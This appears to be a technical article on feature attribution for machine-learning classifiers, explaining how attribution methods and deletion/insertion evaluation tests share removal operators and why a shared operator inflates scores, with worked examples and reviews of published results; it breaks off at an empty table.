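# Shared removal operators in feature attribution and its evaluation

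## How attribution methods and deletion tests both remove features

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model, one input and one of the model's outputs, such as the probability of the class "cow", and scores each input feature by its importance to that output. The features are pixels or patches in an image and words in a text. Engineers use the scores, usually displayed as a heat map, to see whether a classifier relies on the cow or on the grass around it.

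Many attribution methods remove parts of the input and measure how the model's output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods and described each by how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it condenses the results into one number per feature.

The resulting heat map is hard to check because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) points out that an expert would already have to understand how the network decides in order to provide one. The usual test therefore removes the features that the heat map ranks highest and records how fast the model's output falls. This test also needs a way of removing features, which can be the same one the attribution method used. When the two match, the method tends to score better.

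### One image and one sentence

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability that an image classifier gave to the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the classifier's top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that class fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Plotting the drop in probability at each position gives an occlusion map, which for this photograph peaks at the face.

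The same map can be used to draw a deletion curve, though Zeiler and Fergus did not do this (the deletion score dates from 2018). An evaluator divides the photograph into a grid of squares and ranks them by their drop. Starting with the largest drop, the evaluator paints the squares grey one at a time, leaving earlier squares grey and running the classifier after each step, until the whole picture is grey. The curve plots the probability of "pomeranian" at each step, and its average height is the deletion score. A lower score is better, since a good map should put first the squares whose loss lowers that probability soonest. If the grid matches the positions of the sliding square, the first step needs no new run of the classifier, because the classifier already processed the photograph with the face covered to make the map.

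Text works the same way. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "a slow but wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive (the numbers here are invented). Removing "wonderful" lowers the probability to 0.35, so that word gets an attribution of 0.55. Likewise, "film" gets 0.03, "but" 0.02, "a" 0.00 and "slow" −0.05. Deleting the words from highest to lowest attribution leaves "a slow but film" (0.35), "a slow but" (0.30), "a slow" (0.20), "slow" (0.15) and finally an empty string, for which the classifier still returns a probability, say 0.50. The deletion score is the average over all six inputs, including the original, which is 0.40.

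Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical phrase such as "A slow but film", and covering a dog's face with a grey square doesn't produce a photograph of a dog without a face. Attribution methods and deletion tests both rely on inputs like these.

### What a removal operator leaves behind and what it adds

Most image classifiers take a picture of fixed size and have no way to represent missing pixels, so removed pixels must be replaced with something. The removal operator $R(x, u)$ returns the input $x$ with the features in the set $u$ made absent. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write it $\Pi(x, u)$ and call it a baseline function. In the Pomeranian example $R$ paints squares grey, and in the film example it drops words. If $R$ picks its replacements at random, we average the model's output over several draws.

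The simplest operators replace every removed pixel with the same reference value. Zero means black, unless the data have already been centred, as in the experiments in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022). Zero is then the average colour of the dataset, so the zero and dataset-mean operators are the same. A pixel that was already close to the reference value hardly changes, so its information remains. A flat region also has an outline, which can affect the model's prediction. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced the deletion and insertion scores in this form, warns that an oval piece of photograph on a flat canvas may be classified as a "balloon".

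Blur replaces a pixel with an average of its neighbours, which avoids hard edges but preserves much of the information. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain. Noise destroys more information, but it adds high-frequency texture that ordinary photographs lack. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion, by Zhou and colleagues, that uses random pixel values instead of the grey square. The term "noise" also covers two different operators. Gevaert and colleagues replace the pixel with a random value, whereas Picard and colleagues, in their theoretical treatment, add a random number to it, so the original value remains part of the sum.

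Other operators fill the gap with realistic content. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) tested patches from random training images, a classical inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole, and inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A patch from another image adds that image's content, which can push the output toward the wrong class. Content generated by a diffusion model can do the same, and because the model works from the surroundings, it may also restore part of the object that $R$ should remove. The shape of the hole can also reveal what was removed, since a hole that follows a dog's contour preserves that contour.

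Deleting a word from a text requires no filler, but it moves the later words up and often breaks the grammar. Replacing the word with a mask token, the placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during pretraining, keeps the other words in position but inserts a symbol that may never have appeared in the classifier's own training examples. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and can skip some of them. Blücher and colleagues found that skipping patches affected such a model's output much as diffusion inpainting did.

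How completely a feature is removed depends on the model as well as on $R$. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 classifiers that had been trained differently. When mean-coloured patches covered much of the image, the standard classifier stopped predicting the correct class, while the other, trained with heavy image augmentation, still predicted it confidently. Picard and colleagues tested images that contained only the replacement. If all the features were gone, the model should favour no class, yet with most of the operators they tried, it confidently predicted one. It is therefore unsurprising that rankings of attribution methods can change with the operator.

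### Where the operator enters the formulas

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $f$ the output under explanation. Occlusion removes one feature (or one patch) at a time:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(R(x, \{i\}))$$

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the effect of feature $i$ over every set $S$ of other features that could be present with it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = f(R(x, N \setminus S))$$

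$R$ affects every term of the sum through $v$. Occlusion is the single term in which all the other features are present. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice programs estimate the sum from a sample. For a given $v$, the Shapley value is the only way of sharing credit that satisfies a short list of axioms, and people sometimes cite this uniqueness as a reason to use it. A different $R$ gives a different $v$, so, as Blücher and colleagues stress, one model and one input have as many Shapley values as there are ways of removing features.

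Integrated gradients uses the operator more sparingly. It starts from a reference input $x'$, often an all-black image, and adds up the gradient of the output along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

One can read the reference $x'$ as $R(x, N)$, the input with every feature removed. All features fade in together along the path from $x'$ to $x$, so no subset is ever removed on its own. The reference value still matters because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the input and the reference, $x_i - x'_i$. With a black reference, a black pixel therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it.

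On the side of the tests, let $u_k$ be the $k$ features that the attribution ranks highest. Then

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(R(x, u_k)), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(R'(x, N \setminus u_k))$$

The insertion score starts from an emptied input and restores the most important features first, so higher is better. The second operator has a prime because it can differ from the first, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) accordingly defines the two scores with separate mask functions. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred image for insertion because blur gave every method a higher score. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant because "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and blurring small regions does not do that. The deletion score does not distinguish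 between fooling a classifier and removing its evidence.

They report a deletion score of 0.142 and an insertion score of 0.662 for sliding-window occlusion on a ResNet-50 classifier with ImageNet photographs. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when they use the same $R$, because some papers run the curve to the end and others stop early. Gevaert and colleagues, for example, stop after at most 15% of the pixels.

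For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language classifiers, state the same quantities as drops from the original output. If $r$ is the set of words that the explanation selects,

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(R(x, r)), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R(x, N \setminus r))$$

In one of their examples, the answer to a multiple-choice question is "Forest". Erasing the selected words should lower the model's confidence in "Forest", which gives a high comprehensiveness. Keeping only those words should leave the confidence high, which gives a sufficiency near zero. In the film example, selecting "wonderful" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.55, and if the word alone scores 0.93, the sufficiency is −0.03. When a method gives words graded scores instead of selecting some, DeYoung and colleagues average the measure over the top 1,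 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, which makes it close to an inverted deletion curve.

### Two orders, and a random one

A test can remove features from the top of the ranking or from the bottom. Under most-relevant-first removal, the output should collapse early, so a low average is good. Under least-relevant-first removal, the output should stay high for as long as possible, so a high average is good. Gevaert and colleagues observe that least-relevant-first removal and the insertion score are the same measurement if both use the same operator and run to the end. In the film sentence, for example, deleting "slow", "a", "but", "film" and "wonderful" in that order produces the same strings, in reverse, as restoring the words starting with "wonderful".

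Equation 3 in the January 2024 preprint by Blücher and colleagues wrongly labels most-relevant-first as "higher better" and least-relevant-first as "lower better". The labels should be reversed, as in the paper's diagram of the curves and in Equation 5, where the most-relevant-first score is subtracted from the least-relevant-first score and a large difference is good. The mistake may come from Equation 2, which, read literally, keeps the leading features and removes the rest.

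Results from either order need a comparison, because removing enough features in any order lowers the output. Researchers therefore also run the test with the features in random order. DeYoung and colleagues did this for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. Ranking words by a simple gradient method gave a comprehensiveness of 0.142, against 0.058 for random order (higher is better), and a sufficiency of 0.112, against 0.330 (lower is better). The gradient method had clearly identified some words that mattered to the classifier. The random curve also depends on $R$ and on the model. With diffusion inpainting it stays high, because the partly repainted pictures still contain evidence that the classifier can use.

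### The out-of-distribution objection

A half-grey photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images in the training data, so training did not determine how the model should respond to it. When the output drops after a removal, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliarity of the remaining image, and a deletion curve does not separate the two. The same objection applies to attribution methods that remove features. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on inputs with the top-ranked features already removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Gevaert and colleagues reply that a retrained model can learn to use other parts of the image, so the result no longer applies to the model that needed explaining. They prefer to stop at 15% of the pixels, before the image differs too much from the training data, which reduces the problem but does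 not eliminate it. Samek and colleagues ranked the pixels of a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog by integrated gradients and replaced the top 10% by inpainting, which they chose to avoid visible artefacts. The picture still looked almost intact, but the classifier, a VGG-16, had lost most of its score for the dog.

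## Why a shared removal operator gives a better score

For a linear model, we can work out every attribution and deletion score by hand. This lets us see why a method tends to do well on a test that removes features the same way the method does, and why the better score need not come from a better explanation.

### The best deletion order for a linear model

Take $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight $w_i$ per feature, and an operator that replaces feature $i$ with a reference value $r_i$. Removing the features in the set $u$ lowers the output by

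$$f(x) - f(R(x,u)) = \sum_{i \in u} c_i, \qquad c_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

Feature $i$ contributes the same amount $c_i$ no matter which other features have already been removed. After $k$ removals, the output is therefore lowest if the $k$ features with the largest $c_i$ are gone. Removing features in decreasing order of $c_i$ achieves this for every $k$, so no other order has a lower deletion score.

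Three of the attribution methods defined above return exactly $c_i$ if they use the same reference $r$. Occlusion does so by the formula above, with a single feature in $u$. The Shapley value is also $c_i$, because the effect of feature $i$ is the same in every set. (*The many Shapley values for model explanation*, a 2019 paper, calls the version with a fixed reference input "Baseline Shapley".) For integrated gradients, the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere along the path, so the integral is $w_i$ and the attribution is $w_i(x_i - r_i)$.

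Let $w = (1, 3, 2)$, $x = (4, 1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, so that $f(x) = 9$. With the reference $(0, 0, 0)$, the attributions are $(4, 3, 2)$ and the order of removal is 1, 2, 3. With the reference $(3, 0, 2)$, they are $(1, 3, -2)$ and the order is 2, 1, 3. The table gives the model's output as each test removes features in each order.

| Features removed | Zero reference, order 1, 2, 3 | Zero reference, order 2, 1, 3 | Reference (3, 0, 2), order 1, 2, 3 | Reference (3, 0, 2), order 2, 1, 3 |
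|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean (deletion score) | 4.00 | 4.25 | 7.25 | 6.75 |

Each order gets the better score on the test that shares its reference. Both attributions are correct about the model. The values $(4, 3, 2)$ add up to 9 and account for the difference between the output, 9, and the output at the zero reference, 0. The values $(1, 3, -2)$ add up to 2 and account for the difference between 9 and the output at $(3, 0, 2)$, which is 7. Feature 1 matters a lot in the first comparison and little in the second because its value, 4, is far from 0 but close to 3. An evaluator who ran only the zero-reference test would conclude that the attribution with the zero reference was more faithful, when it scored better only because it used the same reference as the test.

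The scores of the two tests can't be compared, since one curve ends at 0 and the other at 7. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) show how much the reference image can change a score in practice. They scored one heat map of an albatross photograph, made for an EfficientNet-B0 classifier, and the deletion score was 0.270 with a black reference image and 0.981 with a blurred one.

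A different reference doesn't always change the order of the features. It changes $c_i$ by $w_i$ times the change in $r_i$, but if one feature's $c_i$ is far above the rest, that feature may stay on top under any plausible reference, in which case a mismatch doesn't lower the score.

### How far the derivation extends

For a linear model, if the operator draws each $r_i$ at random, independently of the other features, the average drop is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the mean of $r_i$. Random replacement values therefore give the same best order as their mean. With inpainting, the replacement value depends on which surroundings are still visible, so the effect of removing a feature depends on which others have been removed, and the drops are no longer additive even though the model is linear.

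The same argument holds for any additive model, linear or not. An additive model's output is a sum of separate functions $f_i(x_i)$, so $c_i$ becomes $f_i(x_i) - f_i(r_i)$. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) confirms that the two methods in its title agree for every additive model whose functions $f_i$ are differentiable.

Hama and colleagues also consider models that apply an increasing function to an additive one. Logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The conversion makes the effect of one feature depend on the others, but a lower sum still gives a lower probability. The best deletion order is therefore the same as for the additive model. Hama and colleagues prove that Shapley values give this order, as do integrated gradients if the increasing function is differentiable. Occlusion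 gives it too, since a larger fall in the sum always means a larger fall in the probability. The three methods give different values but the same ranking, and the deletion score depends only on the ranking.

Neural networks are not additive in general, but some come close. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) trained a very shallow network to classify the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. The network behaved almost linearly, meaning that each word's contribution hardly changed with context, and the attribution methods they compared gave equivalent results.

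Hama and colleagues also report a case where the reference seems to matter in a deeper network, a multilayer perceptron that predicts the invariant mass of electron pairs recorded at CERN. They tested gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. On a linear model this gives $w_i x_i$, which equals $c_i$ only when the reference is zero. They scored each method by the area between its deletion curve and a straight line joining the curve's ends, averaged over 2,000 collisions. A larger area is better. When the reference was the average collision, which is zero once the inputs are standardized, gradient times input scored 5.96 and integrated gradients 6.86. When the reference was another recorded collision, the scores were 1.84 and 10.64. Integrated gradients used the test's reference both times, whereas gradient times input cannot use one. Part of the gap may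 instead arise because gradient times input relies on the slope at a single point, which can mislead in a nonlinear model.

### Setting features to zero or adding noise

Picard and colleagues use two propositions about linear models to explain why rankings of methods change with the operator. By Proposition 3.1, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all minimize the deletion score when the test sets removed features to zero, provided that occlusion and integrated gradients also use zero as their reference. This is the case $r = 0$ of the derivation above, with RISE added. RISE scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that keep it. If a mask keeps each other feature with probability one half, the score on a linear model is $b + \tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x + w_i x_i)$, which ranks features by $w_i x_i$. The published proof omits a minus sign and gives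 integrated gradients as half their true value, but neither error affects the conclusion.

In Proposition 3.2, Picard and colleagues claim that saliency and SmoothGrad minimize the deletion score when the test removes each feature by adding a random number $\xi$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Saliency is the gradient of the output, and SmoothGrad is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, so on a linear model both return the weights $w$.

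As stated, the claim is false. The "removed" value is $r_i = x_i + \xi$, so $c_i = -\xi w_i$, or $-\tfrac{1}{2} w_i$ on average. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. To keep the curve low, the test should remove the feature with the smallest weight first, but saliency puts the largest first. In the example above, with $w = (1, 3, 2)$, saliency removes the features in the order 2, 3, 1. The average outputs are 9, 10.5, 11.5 and 12, which gives a deletion score of 10.75, the worst of the six possible orders. The opposite order, 1, 3, 2, gives 9, 9.5, 10.5 and 12, a score of 10.25. The corollary that extends the proposition to the insertion score fails for the same reason.

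The claim becomes true if the test subtracts the random number instead of adding it, or if the attribution is $-w$. If the noise averages zero, the expected output of a linear model never changes, so every order ties. In all these versions, $c_i$ does not depend on the inputs $x_i$. The best order for a test that adds noise therefore depends on the weights alone, while the best order for a test that sets features to zero depends on $w_i x_i$. Picard and colleagues need this part of the argument, and it holds.

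A test can also record how far the output moves in either direction. If it adds Gaussian noise of equal strength to the features in $u$, the output of a linear model moves by a random amount whose average size is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_{i \in u} w_i^2}$, so the best order sorts features by absolute weight. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, ran this kind of test on a neural network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They took the features that each method ranked lowest, either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them, and measured the absolute change in the prediction, which should be small if the ranking is good. When they set features to zero, the best methods were occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient times input, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits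 a simple linear model to the outputs for many copies of the input with some features removed. When they added noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad were best. The same split appeared when they perturbed the highest-ranked features, and on a second dataset about home loans.

The two groups of methods measure different things, as an example from Ancona and colleagues shows. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The investor has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, so \$105,000 of the predicted total comes from $x_1$ and \$10,000 from $x_2$ (the paper misprints the latter as \$1,000). Removing $x_1$ would therefore lower the total more, but an extra dollar in $x_2$ would add \$10, compared with \$1.05 for $x_1$. A test that sets investments to zero gives a better score to the ranking by total contribution, while a test that changes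 them slightly gives a better score to the gradient.

Han and colleagues also prove a more general result, which they call a "no free lunch theorem". They treat an explanation as a simple model that imitates $f$ near the input, and show that if it is accurate for one kind of perturbation, there is always another kind for which its error is at least the distance between $f$ and the class of simple models. If $f$ and the simple models are all linear, that distance is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any error. Yet the ranking in the three-feature example still depended on the reference. A shared operator therefore gives a better score for two reasons. Some explanations are accurate only for certain perturbations, and each reference defines a different comparison even when the explanations are exact.

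### Tests that occlusion passes by construction

Sometimes the test measures the same quantity that the method reports. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, say that an explanation "solves" a metric for a given input if no other explanation scores better on that metric. Their Theorem 1 states that occlusion solves two text metrics that remove single words.

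One of them is a rank correlation. The evaluator deletes each word on its own, records the drop in the model's output, and computes how well the ranking of the drops agrees with the ranking of the attributions. Occlusion attributions are those drops. The two rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible value. (If every word causes the same drop, there is nothing to rank and the correlation is undefined.)

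The other metric asks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. Let $f$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Occlusion ranks the word whose deletion lowers $f$ most first. With two classes, the prediction changes when $f$ falls below one half, so if deleting any one word would change the prediction, deleting occlusion's top-ranked word will change it.

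With three or more classes, this second part of the theorem can fail. Suppose the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Deleting word A changes them to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and deleting word B changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Occlusion ranks A first because deleting it lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.20, compared with 0.15 for B, but only deleting B changes the prediction. Both parts of the theorem also assume that the method and the test delete words in the same way. If occlusion removed the word and the test replaced it with a mask token, the drops in probability would differ and neither proof would hold.

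A perfect score on such a metric does not indicate whether occlusion explains the model well. Zhou and Shah illustrate a weakness of the class-change metric with the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Deleting any one of the three adjectives leaves two that support the same positive prediction, so the prediction stays the same whichever word is deleted first.

### Where occlusion loses on its own operator

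Redundancy of this kind also breaks the link between occlusion and the deletion score. Let

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

with all three inputs equal to 1 and a reference of 0, so that $f(x) = 1.3$. Features 1 and 2 are like two adjectives that each suffice for a positive verdict. Removing either one alone changes nothing, and removing feature 3 costs 0.3. The occlusion attributions are therefore $(0, 0, 0.3)$. A deletion test with the same zero reference removes feature 3 first, and the outputs are 1.3, 1.0, 1.0 and 0, a score of 0.825.

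The Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$, because features 1 and 2 share the credit for the maximum equally. Removing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 and 0, for a score of 0.725, the lowest of any order. The average over all six orders is about 0.817, so occlusion does slightly worse than a random order on a test that uses its own operator. The result for integrated gradients depends on how the software assigns the gradient, because the path from 0 to $x$ runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the maximum has no unique gradient. If the software splits the gradient evenly between the two features, the result is the best order. If it assigns all of it to feature 1, the order is 1, 3, 2 and the score is 0.9, the worst possible.

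Ancona and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. They took an image of a zero and set its pixels to zero one at a time, following the ranking from occlusion or from integrated gradients, both of which also used zero as their reference. The output fell faster at first with the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels it had fallen further with the integrated gradients ranking. Their explanation is that occlusion measures each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients also capture pixels that matter only together.

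Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which a method satisfies if, for every set of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the change in output when all $n$ are removed. Occlusion satisfies it for $n = 1$ by construction, and integrated gradients satisfy it when $n$ is the total number of features. They prove that all the methods they study, including gradient times input, satisfy it for every $n$ only if the model is linear, because one number per feature is too few to record how the features interact.

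Shapley values average a feature's effect over sets of every size, but an insertion or deletion curve uses that effect at just one point in one sequence, so ranking features by Shapley value can miss the best order. The following numbers illustrate a counterexample constructed by Hama and colleagues. Restoring feature 1, 2 or 3 to an emptied input raises the output from 0 to 3, 2 or 1 respectively, but features 1 and 2 overlap, so restoring both gives 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Restoring the features in that order gives the outputs 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, an insertion score of 2.75. Once feature 1 is present, feature 2 adds only 0.5 while feature 3 adds 1, so the order 1, 3, 2 scores higher, at 2.875. For deletion, the Shapley order is the best one in this example.

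### Three degrees of matching

A test and an attribution method can use the same removal operator, remove the same sets of features, or optimize the same quantity. Each is a closer match than the one before, and distinguishing them helps when reading a claim that a test favours a method.

Matched evaluation requires only a shared operator, which is the weakest form of matching. Sharing the operator guarantees the best possible deletion score for occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients if the operator uses fixed reference values and the model is additive or an increasing function of an additive model. For other models, it gives a reason to expect a better score but doesn't guarantee one. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) presents the same expectation for two ways of computing Shapley values. One replaces absent features with reference values, and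 the other averages over real data points that resemble the input in the features still present. Each should do better on a test that handles absent features the same way. The paper bases this on "intuitive grounds" and offers no proof.

A method and a test match more closely if they also remove the same sets of features. Occlusion and the single-word metrics both remove one word at a time, which is why Theorem 1 holds. A deletion curve removes a growing set of features, and occlusion uses only the first two inputs on the curve, the original and the one without the top-ranked feature. Removing the same sets can matter more than sharing an operator. Zhou and Shah tested a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on short film reviews, deleting words outright and averaging comprehensiveness over every number of deleted words (higher is better). Occlusion deletes words in the same way, but it scored only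 0.509, against 0.612 for estimated Shapley values and 0.682 for LIME, which both use inputs with several words missing. A random order scored 0.218.

An attribution method matches the test most closely when it chooses the removal order that gets the best score. With three features, a program can try all six orders. Removing whichever feature lowers the output most at each step can miss the best order. In the example with the maximum, that rule removes feature 3 first and ends up at 0.825, like occlusion. Longer inputs have far too many orders to try, so Zhou and Shah use beam search, which keeps several promising partial orders at once. Because the search selects an explanation for its score, we would need other evidence that the explanation describes the model.

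To measure the effect of the operator alone, an experiment has to hold the other two kinds of matching fixed. This is easy with occlusion. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) observes that how a method removes features and how it combines the results are independent choices, so one can change only the operator in occlusion. Running occlusion with two operators, and scoring both versions on two deletion tests, one with each operator, gives a two-by-two comparison like the one in the three-feature example, but on a real network.

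## How large the advantage of a shared operator is

Two papers on text classifiers together nearly make this two-by-two comparison. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed a version of occlusion that uses a language model as its removal operator and reported that it did better than older versions. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, repeated the comparison with a second test and got the opposite ranking.

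### Occlusion with a language model

Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid out-of-distribution sentences. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Older methods replace a token (a word or punctuation mark) with a filler symbol called the padding token. Replacing the second comma this way lowers the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look important.

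The proposed method, input marginalization, uses BERT to predict which tokens could fill the gap. It runs the classifier with each candidate and averages the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities. For the second comma, the candidates include "a", with a BERT probability of 0.009 and a classifier output of 0.977, and "not", with a probability of 0.002 and an output of 0.457. Inserting "not" changes the classifier's output a lot, but BERT gives it such a low probability that these two candidates together lower the average by only about 0.001.

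Kim and colleagues changed the deletion test in the same way, replacing each token with one sampled from BERT's predictions. The test stops at 20% of the tokens because BERT predicts less well when much of the sentence is missing. On 700 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, input marginalization scored 0.4972 (lower is better). Occlusion scored 0.5170 when it overwrote words with the unknown-word token and 0.5284 when it used the padding token. Only input marginalization used BERT, as the test did.

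Pham and colleagues reproduced this lead with a BERT-based classifier. They then added a version of occlusion that deletes the word, and an ordinary deletion test that also stops at 20%. They ran everything on SST-2 and on e-SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their replacement test always inserts the language model's most likely token instead of sampling one. The table gives the deletion scores. Its last two rows come from a repeat of the experiment in which RoBERTa supplied the replacement words.

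| Dataset and language model | What the test does | Input marginalization | Occlusion, padding token | Occlusion, unknown-word token | Occlusion, plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | Deletes words | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | **0.4241** |
| SST-2, BERT | Replaces words | **0.4922** | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Deletes words | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | **0.2506** |
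| e-SNLI, BERT | Replaces words | **0.2816** | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Deletes words | 0.4981 | 0.4524 | 0.4595 | **0.4416** |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Replaces words | **0.4798** | 0.5037 | 0.5087 | 0.4998 |

Input marginalization ranks first in every test that replaces words and last in every test that deletes them. Its reported lead depended on a test that filled gaps with the same language model that the method uses.

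The first and last columns of scores form the two-by-two comparison, which we can use to estimate the advantage of a shared operator. On SST-2 with BERT, the two matched scores average 0.458 and the two mismatched ones 0.490, a difference of 0.032. The same calculation gives 0.096 on e-SNLI and 0.038 with RoBERTa. If we instead average each method over both tests, plain deletion is ahead by 0.017, 0.045 and 0.018. The advantage of sharing the operator was therefore about twice the difference between the two methods, which is enough to change which one wins. The estimate is rough because it treats the two tests as having the same scale, and the methods differ more on the test that deletes words.

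### Why the match helped, and whether the method is any good

Part of the advantage comes from words that BERT can predict from context. One SST-2 sentence calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. With "stepping" hidden, BERT gives that word a probability of 0.979, so input marginalization mostly puts the same word back and the attribution is close to zero. A test that inserts BERT's most likely word also puts "stepping" back, so the curve doesn't change at that step. The best order for such a test leaves predictable words until late, and input marginalization ranks them low. A test that deletes words removes "stepping", and if the classifier relied on it, the low rank lowers input marginalization's score.

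Pham and colleagues consider this a flaw in the method. The attribution of "stepping" stayed near zero even after they randomized the classifier's weights, so it carried little information about that classifier. Such words are common. BERT correctly guessed a hidden word about 49% of the time on film reviews, 60% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, a dataset of questions about paragraphs. If the question is what a word adds, zero is a reasonable value for one that the rest of the sentence already implies, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which words the classifier reads.

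To compare the methods without a deletion curve, Pham and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10% of words from the SST-2 training and test sentences and retrained the classifier. A larger drop in accuracy means the method found words the classifier needed. Accuracy fell from about 92.6% to 74.6% with the plain-deletion ranking, 76.2% with input marginalization and 89.2% with a random ranking. The difference between plain deletion and input marginalization had a p-value of 0.037. In the other five comparisons, which removed more words or filled the gaps with BERT, the difference could have been due to chance, so the retraining results are better evidence of a tie than of an advantage for plain deletion.

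The rankings were also compared with words that people had highlighted as important. On film reviews, the overlap was 0.276 for plain deletion and 0.238 for input marginalization, where 1 is perfect agreement. On MultiRC, the gap was wider, at 0.089 against 0.044. However, people highlight the words they would use themselves, and a classifier may use something else.

Pham and colleagues describe the original evidence for input marginalization as one metric on one dataset, but they overlook a comparison that Kim and colleagues made with the sentiment tags SST-2 provides for individual words. In 100 sentences, the ten highest-ranked words included 72% of the positively tagged words with input marginalization and 64% with the padding token. The tags don't depend on either method's removal operator, so input marginalization may well be better than overwriting words with padding. The comparison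 doesn't show whether it is better than deleting words, which is what Pham and colleagues tested.

Realistic replacements may also matter less when only one word is missing. Deleting a single word lowered the classifier's accuracy on film reviews by 3.5 percentage points, and replacing it with BERT's suggestion lowered accuracy by 2.2. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words LIME deletes with BERT's suggestions, LIME's rankings did slightly better in all their retraining tests, including the one that deletes words without replacing them. A realistic operator can therefore improve a method somewhat even on a test that doesn't share it. The rankings did not agree better with the human highlights, however.

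### Shapley values with four operators

For images, Blücher and colleagues ran a larger version of the same design. They divided ImageNet photographs into 25 regions, few enough for the sampled Shapley values to converge, and explained a standard ResNet-50. Four operators were cheap enough for both the method and the test:

- the mean colour of the dataset;
- a patch from a random training image;
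- a single colour sampled from the photograph itself, which they call the histogram operator;
- classical inpainting, which they call cv2 after the software library.

Their main score, the symmetric score, subtracts the most-relevant-first average from the least-relevant-first average, so higher is better and a random order scores zero.

The table shows how far each version of the Shapley values fell behind the matched version, in thousandths of a point. A negative number means the mismatched version was ahead. The upper four rows use the symmetric score, and the lower four use the deletion score, which is based on most-relevant-first removal alone.

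| Score | Operator in the test | Shapley, mean colour | Shapley, training patch | Shapley, histogram | Shapley, cv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
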